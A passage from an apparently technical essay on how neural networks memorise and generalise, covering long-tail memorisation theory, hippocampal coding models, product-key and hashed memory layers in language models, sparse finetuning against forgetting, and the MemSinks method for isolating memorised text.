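All four explanations link larger datasets to shared features, so finding that link does not distinguish between them. Changing the size of the network is a better test. If networks switch to shared features because they run out of capacity, a network with twice the capacity should switch at twice as much data. If the switch depends on efficiency, extra capacity should matter much less. If it depends on which solution the network learns faster, a larger network may be more likely to memorise first, but it can still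 generalise later.

In modular arithmetic, models with spare capacity still generalised, which counts against capacity as the only explanation. In the text experiments by Morris and colleagues, however, the switch moved with capacity. The tasks themselves may explain the difference. One short rule answers every question in modular arithmetic, so a network that has learned it has nothing left to memorise. General knowledge of language predicts only part of a sequence, so a model can keep reducing its training loss by memorising the rest until it runs out of capacity.

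Ungrokking fits the efficiency argument, which concerns the solution training ends with rather than the one it finds first. Learning speed can't easily explain it, because the network already has the general circuit when training on the smaller dataset begins.

Jermyn found that the strength of weight decay did not affect when features appeared in the toy networks. The efficiency argument also predicts no effect, so varying the strength of weight decay is a less useful test than it first appears.

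### Rare examples still need memorising

Larger datasets do not remove every reason to memorise. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that even the most accurate possible learner has to memorise some labels if its data have a long tail. Data have a long tail when many rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share of the dataset. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many combinations of species, viewpoint and background, and most of these combinations are uncommon.

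If a kind of example appears only once in the training set, its label may not be predictable from the other examples. It could be an outlier of a kind that will almost never occur again, or it could belong to a kind that makes up about one in every N new inputs, in which case memorising it will help with those inputs. One example is not enough for a learner to distinguish the two cases, so its best strategy is to memorise the example in both.

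Feldman proves that the expected error is at least

lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-only examples that the learner gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In his numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/N. Failing to fit any of them would add about 0.17 × 0.47 = 8 percentage points to the error, or 7 if there are ten classes and the learner guesses correctly one time in ten.

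With ten times as many examples from the same 50,000 kinds, these formulas give a once-only share of 2.4% and a loss of about 3 percentage points from not memorising. Memorising helps less, but the number of once-only examples rises from about 8,500 to 11,900 because many kinds that were missing from the smaller dataset now appear once. A network that gave each once-only example its own neuron would need more neurons for the larger dataset, though far fewer than one per training example.

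Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and scored each image for counterfactual memorisation, using the probability of a correct label instead of the loss. On ImageNet, 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images.

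They also looked for pairs in which memorising a training image made a network at least 15 percentage points more likely to label a test image correctly. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for almost all of the drop in accuracy across the whole test set. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

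In this kind of memorisation, whatever part of the network stores the training image must also respond to the similar test image. So, unlike a pure lookup table, it acts more like a detector for a rare feature that occurred once in training.

Another experiment suggests that memorised images do not have dedicated units in the last hidden layer. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its hidden layers fixed and trained 4,000 new output layers on random subsets of the images. If an image relied on its own unit in the last hidden layer, an output layer trained without that image could not learn the right weight for that unit and would probably mislabel the image. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained each time. The earlier layers had apparently already given memorised images codes similar to those of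 other images in their class.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting evidence from language tasks, but warns that memorising can reduce accuracy if many labels are wrong. It also notes that it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

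### What a memorising network needs to generalise

A network can fit every label with few parameters without having found shared features. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied data with two classes that are at least a fixed distance apart. They proved that for almost any such distribution, some network with about √N parameters fits all the training labels but has at most 51% accuracy on new inputs. This network uses the same digit-packing method as the construction by Vardi and colleagues.

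This result narrows the argument from capacity, because limiting the number of parameters does not force a network to generalise if each parameter can hold enough bits. Either the total information the parameters can hold must be limited, or training must favour solutions that generalise.

The network's width matters too. For any fixed width, Yu and colleagues found data with more input dimensions than that width, on which every memorising network of that width is at most 51% accurate, however many examples it has fitted. Such a network is too narrow to represent the true rule.

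They also describe an algorithm that does generalise. Imagine a ball around each possible input, with a radius of slightly less than a third of the distance to the nearest input of the other class. Let S be the smallest number of these balls that covers all the data. To reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs about

N = S ln(S/δ) / ε

training examples. If 1,000 balls are enough, an error of 10% with 99% probability takes about 115,000 examples. With that many, almost every new input falls in a ball that already contains a training example. The algorithm covers the training examples with regions that each contain only one class, so a single region can serve many examples.

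The network can have up to about N²d parameters, or about 10¹³ for 115,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions. S can grow exponentially with the input dimension. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm was less accurate than ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent. Yu and colleagues present it mainly as a theoretical result.

### Examples and concepts side by side

A memory can store both individual examples and what they have in common. *Distinguishing examples while building concepts in hippocampal and artificial networks* (Kang and Toyoizumi, 2024) models CA3, part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. CA3 receives the same information by two routes. The direct route produces dense codes, in which similar inputs have similar patterns of activity. The other route passes through the dentate gyrus, which makes the codes sparser and less alike.

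Their model has 2,048 neurons and stores pictures of sneakers, trousers and coats. Each picture has a sparse code with about 41 active neurons (2%) and a dense code with about 410 (20%). Given the average correlations in the model, two sparse codes share about one active neuron, while two dense codes share about 110. The model combines both codes in the same connections, giving the sparse one nine times as much weight.

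A threshold on the neurons' activity determines which code the model recalls. With a high threshold, the model recalled individual pictures even when it had stored many of them, but with a low one it could do so only if it had stored one or two of each kind. As it stored more, recall at the low threshold first failed, and then every sneaker led to the same pattern, which resembled an average sneaker. Examples merge similarly in the Hopfield network, but here only the codes that overlapped a lot merged. More data therefore does not force examples to merge if their codes are sparse and distinct enough, at least until the memory reaches its capacity. These codes still use many neurons per picture, and each neuron can be part of the codes for several pictures.

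*A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* describes a model with a similar division between two pathways. The sparser pathway encoded what distinguished individual examples, while the less sparse one learned more slowly and detected what members of a category had in common.

Kang and Toyoizumi tested their model using recordings from rats. Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and their overall activity in CA3 rises and falls with a regular brain rhythm. During the sparse phases, each spike carried more information about the rat's exact position within a cell's preferred area, while during the dense phases, spikes carried more information about which broad part of the track the rat was on. This agrees with the model if exact positions correspond to examples and broad regions to concepts, but the recordings do not directly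 test whether they do.

The same idea can help artificial networks. Kang and Toyoizumi added a loss term that encouraged a network to form both correlated and decorrelated codes. When a network had to distinguish individual examples and also sort them into classes, using both kinds of code could give better results than using either alone.

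## Networks designed with separate memory slots

Designers can give a network a separate store for specific information, so that it does not have to develop one in training. The store consists of slots, each with a key, which determines when the network uses the slot, and a value, which the slot contributes to the output. A template unit is a slot whose key is a training example and whose value is that example's label. Storage grows with the number of slots, but if the network can find the right slot without checking them all, a million slots take hardly more computation per input than a thousand.

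### Finding the best slots among a million

A memory layer first turns its input into a list of numbers called the query, q. Each slot i has a key cᵢ and a value vᵢ, and its score is the dot product q · cᵢ. The layer selects the k slots with the highest scores and outputs

Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q · cᵢ) / Σ exp(q · cⱼ),

where both sums run over the selected slots only. This is a Nadaraya–Watson average of the best matches, with trained keys and values instead of stored examples and labels.

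Using only k values means the last step takes little computation, but the layer must still score every key to find the best ones, as *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) points out. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues removed the need to score every key in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) by building the keys from halves. Their layer stores two lists of, say, 1,024 half-keys. Each combination of one half-key from each list is the key of one slot, which gives 1,024² = 1,048,576 slots. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes the slots as a grid, in which a row and a column together give a slot's address.

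To find the best slots, the layer splits the query into two halves and compares each half with one of the lists. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores. Here is an example with four half-keys in each list, and so 16 slots:

| | Column 1: 4 | Column 2: 3.5 | Column 3: 1 | Column 4: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: 5 | 9 | 8.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Row 2: 3 | 7 | 6.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Row 3: 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
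| Row 4: 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |

To find the best two slots, the layer takes the best two rows and the best two columns, adds up the four combinations and keeps the highest two sums, 9 and 8.5. It never calculates the other 12 sums. The result is still exact, because a slot in row 3 scores lower than both slots above it in rows 1 and 2, so it can't be among the best two. The same argument applies to the columns.

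With a million slots and k = 32, the layer makes 2,048 comparisons with half-keys and then adds 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of scores. According to Lample and colleagues, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 1,000. In their tests, a small transformer with a million slots processed 35,700 words per second with product keys and 1,200 with ordinary keys. With 16,000 slots, the two speeds were almost the same.

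Product keys also save storage. For queries of 512 numbers, the half-keys take about half a million parameters, compared with 537 million for a million full keys. The values can't be compressed this way, and at 1,024 numbers each, they take about a billion parameters.

The drawback is that 1,024 slots share each half-key, so training cannot adjust the key of one slot alone. The keys therefore can't be copies of a million arbitrary examples, and the part of the network that produces the query has to learn to send different inputs to different slots. Lample and colleagues found that test data reached only 26% of the slots in the million-slot layer. Normalising the queries raised the share to 80% and improved the predictions.

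Among larger models trained on 28 billion words of news, a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer predicted text slightly better than a 24-layer transformer without one, and ran almost twice as fast. Many training examples shared each slot. The model searched the memory four times for every token and used 32 slots each time, so even with a million slots, one pass through the training data would use the average slot more than three million times.

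### Memory layers in language models

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, tested product keys in much larger models. They replaced three of a transformer's MLP layers with memory layers that all use the same slots, and trained each model on a trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained a mixture of experts, which contains several alternative MLP blocks and uses only some of them for each token. The table shows results for models with a base of 1.3 billion parameters on two tests of factual questions. (The TriviaQA score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.)

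| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| 16 million slots | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 |
| 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, no memory | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

With 64 million slots, the model came close to Llama 2 7B's score on TriviaQA using a tenth of the training computation. But it had 20 times as many parameters as Llama, so it needed more storage.

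The gains were largest on factual questions. Adding 16 million slots to a base model with 8 billion parameters raised its TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2, although its score on one of the two programming tests fell slightly. Replacing six MLP layers instead of three cancelled the benefit of the extra memory layers, which suggests that a model still needs its ordinary layers. Memory layers are also poorly suited to current hardware, because fetching scattered values takes much longer than the few calculations on them. Berges and colleagues wrote their own GPU code for this step and think more engineering is needed before large-scale use.

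The slots were meant to store simple associations such as birthdays and capital cities. The test scores are consistent with this but cannot show what any one slot contains. With a trillion training tokens and 64 million slots, each slot would be used by about 15,000 tokens on average, even if each token used only one slot. A slot therefore can't be specific to a single passage, though it could be specific to a fact that many passages mention.

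### Learning new facts without losing old ones

In the room-number table, changing one entry doesn't affect the others. But training an ordinary network on new data often damages what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used memory layers to reduce this forgetting. They replaced one MLP layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots.

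Updating every slot that a new fact activates still caused forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes, such as predicting grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for slots that the new fact uses unusually often. They recorded which slots the model used on 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and gave each slot the score

(its share of all slot uses in the new batch) × log(1,001 / (1 + number of ordinary batches that use it)).

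A slot that all 1,000 ordinary batches use scores zero, no matter how active it is on the new fact. A slot that none of them uses has its share multiplied by 6.9. Training then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts one after another, each as a batch of 64 paraphrases, and updated 500 slots at a time. Its score on NaturalQuestions, which was not part of the training, fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they instead fine-tuned all the weights of a model without a memory layer, and by 71% when they trained a LoRA adapter. The memory model learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that were trained without them, and also reports little forgetting.

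In these experiments, each fact corresponds to a set of slots rather than a single slot. A million slots have room for 2,000 separate sets of 500, but two new facts can change the same slot because the method compares each fact with ordinary text, not with the facts learned before it.

In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) reduced forgetting in a layer of ordinary neurons. They started from sparse distributed memory, a 1980s model of the brain in which each neuron has a fixed random address and a storage vector. To store a pattern, the memory adds it to the storage vectors of all neurons whose addresses are close to the pattern's own. To recall it, the memory sums the storage vectors of the neurons near the query. A stored pattern close to the query is in more of these neurons than the other patterns are, so it dominates the sum. There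 are usually fewer neurons than patterns, so each neuron holds several patterns in superposition.

Bricken and colleagues turned this into a trainable layer in which only the k most active neurons fire. The layer subtracts the (k + 1)-th highest activation from all the others and sets negative results to zero. With k = 2, activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. The neurons have no biases, and their weights are non-negative and scaled to length 1, so that no neuron can be among the k most active just because its weights are large. Training on a new task then changes only the few neurons that respond to it.

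Training such a layer caused two problems. First, neurons that start far from the data never fire, so they never learn. Bricken and colleagues solved this by letting all neurons fire at first and gradually lowering k. Second, optimisers such as Adam keep changing a neuron after it has stopped firing, because they use an average of past gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent avoids this, and Lin and colleagues also found that it reduced forgetting in their memory layer.

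In the main test, networks learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time, without seeing earlier classes again. Their inputs were the 256 numbers that a separate, fixed network produced for each image. All the networks had 10,000 neurons, and k was 10 in the sparse layer.

| Network | Final accuracy on all ten classes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU layer | 21% |
| ReLU layer with protected weights | 65% |
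| Sparse layer | 71% |
| Model of the fly's memory centre | 82% |
| Sparse layer with protected weights | 86% |
| All classes learned together | 93% |

The ordinary layer did little better than a network that remembers only the last two classes. Protecting weights, which means penalising changes to those that mattered for earlier classes, works well with sparse activity. With 50,000 training images and ten active neurons for each, the average neuron fires for 50 images, so it represents a group of similar images rather than a single one.

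### Slots for fragments of text

A memory needs no search if the text determines the address. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a memory of this kind, called Engram, for language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At every position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and, separately, the last three.

The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Engram treats variants of a word, such as its capitalised form, as the same token, which reduces the vocabulary by 23%. That still leaves about 10 billion possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible triples, too many for each to have its own slot. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns a fragment into a slot number. Several fragments can get the same number, so Engram uses eight tables for each fragment length, each with a different hash function. Two fragments that share a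 slot in one table will almost never do so in all eight.

The retrieved values are the same wherever the fragment occurs, but the fragment's meaning may depend on the context. Engram compares the values with the model's current internal state to calculate a gate between 0 and 1, then multiplies the values by the gate before adding them. If the values don't match the state, the gate is close to zero. The gate was high at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". A slot in this design holds information about a fragment that many texts share, mixed with information about other fragments with the same slot number.

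Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same data and using the same amount of computation per token. One was a mixture of experts, and the other had fewer experts and a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. The memory raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a test of reasoning. The researchers attribute the gain in reasoning to the memory taking over work from the early layers. Without it, a model needs several layers to recognise that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. A memory can't replace the experts, however. In smaller models, the best results came from giving the memory 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token.

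When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in the trained model, it kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on a reading test that supplies the relevant text. They conclude that the memory is the main store of facts. This is doubtful, because adding the memory had raised the TriviaQA score only from 48.8 to 50.7, so a model without it evidently stores almost as many facts elsewhere. The large drop could also occur if the facts are in other layers that rely on the memory to recognise names.

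Because the addresses depend only on the tokens, a computer can keep the tables in its ordinary memory and fetch the values while the GPU is still working on the first layer. With a 100-billion-parameter table, this slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%. A memory layer with product keys has to calculate the query before it can fetch its values. It also works best in the middle of a network, according to Lample and colleagues, whereas a single Engram module worked best in the second layer.

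Companies have since put such memories into larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. The model looks up fragments of two, three and four tokens in 48 tables of about 16 million slots each. For each token it reads one slot per table, which amounts to about 12,000 of the 196 billion parameters. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar memory in a model from another Chinese developer. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) compares the two and notes that Qwen kept a small filter that combines neighbouring positions, while DeepSeek removed it. *NGM* (2026) avoids extra slots by building the values for each fragment from the model's existing token embeddings.

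### Neurons assigned to training sequences

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, came closer to one neuron per example by making some of the active neurons depend on which training sequence the model is processing. They wanted memorised text to be removable, because attempts to find and delete it after training often fail or damage the model.

To investigate why this happens, they first trained a transformer with 344 million parameters on 20,000 short stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switched those neurons off. Removing the natural stories made the model considerably worse at predicting new stories than removing the random tokens did, because the memorised natural text had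 become entangled with the model's general ability.

Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this. They prove, for a two-layer linear network and under several simplifying assumptions, that training does not store a repeated example in its own direction, even if one is available. Spreading the example over directions the network already uses for general features takes smaller weights.

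As a remedy, the researchers divided the neurons into a general group and a memorising group, and let repeated text change only the second. The general neurons learned more slowly because they received no training signal from the repeated stories. Removing the memorising neurons still made the model worse, because both groups had been active throughout training and the general neurons had adapted to the others' output.

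Their own method, MemSinks, trains the general neurons on every sequence and each of the other neurons on only some sequences. In the small model, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer are always active. The remaining 30% form a pool of "memorisation sinks". Each sequence has an identifier that determines which 30% of the pool is active whenever the model trains on that sequence. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

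The method works because training on other sequences reinforces general features but partly erases memorised text. If a sequence appears R times in T training steps, with one sequence per step, then T − R steps can interfere with it in the general neurons, but only about 0.3(T − R) can do so in a given sink neuron. The memorised text therefore builds up in the sinks. Because each sink is often inactive, the general neurons also learn to work without it.

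With the pool switched off, the small model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one, and better than a model that had never seen the repeated stories. On the repeated stories, a normally trained model had a loss close to zero. The MemSinks model's loss was about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, so the general neurons still held some memorised text.

The larger tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the data was general text, but it also included 5,000 stories repeated several times. Switching off the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as, or better than, a model that had seen each story only once.

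Many sequences share each sink, so the sinks are far from dedicated neurons. Each layer of the small model has 4,096 neurons, so the pool contains about 1,229, of which about 369 are active for any one sequence. With 20,100 different sequences, each sink is active for about 6,000 of them. Each sequence has its own combination of sinks, but any two sequences share about 111 sinks. Switching off one sequence's sinks would therefore affect many others, and Ghosal and colleagues only tested removing the whole pool. Making each sink active for more sequences weakens the separation, and the method broke down when each sequence activated 70% of the pool.

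MemSinks also depends on recognising repeated text. It still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well when 50% were. In the larger models, the identifier was a hash of the document's tokens, so a copy with one changed word would normally get a different set of sinks. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet tested whether specially chosen prompts could still extract the text, as adjusted prompt embeddings did with memorised images in Stable Diffusion.
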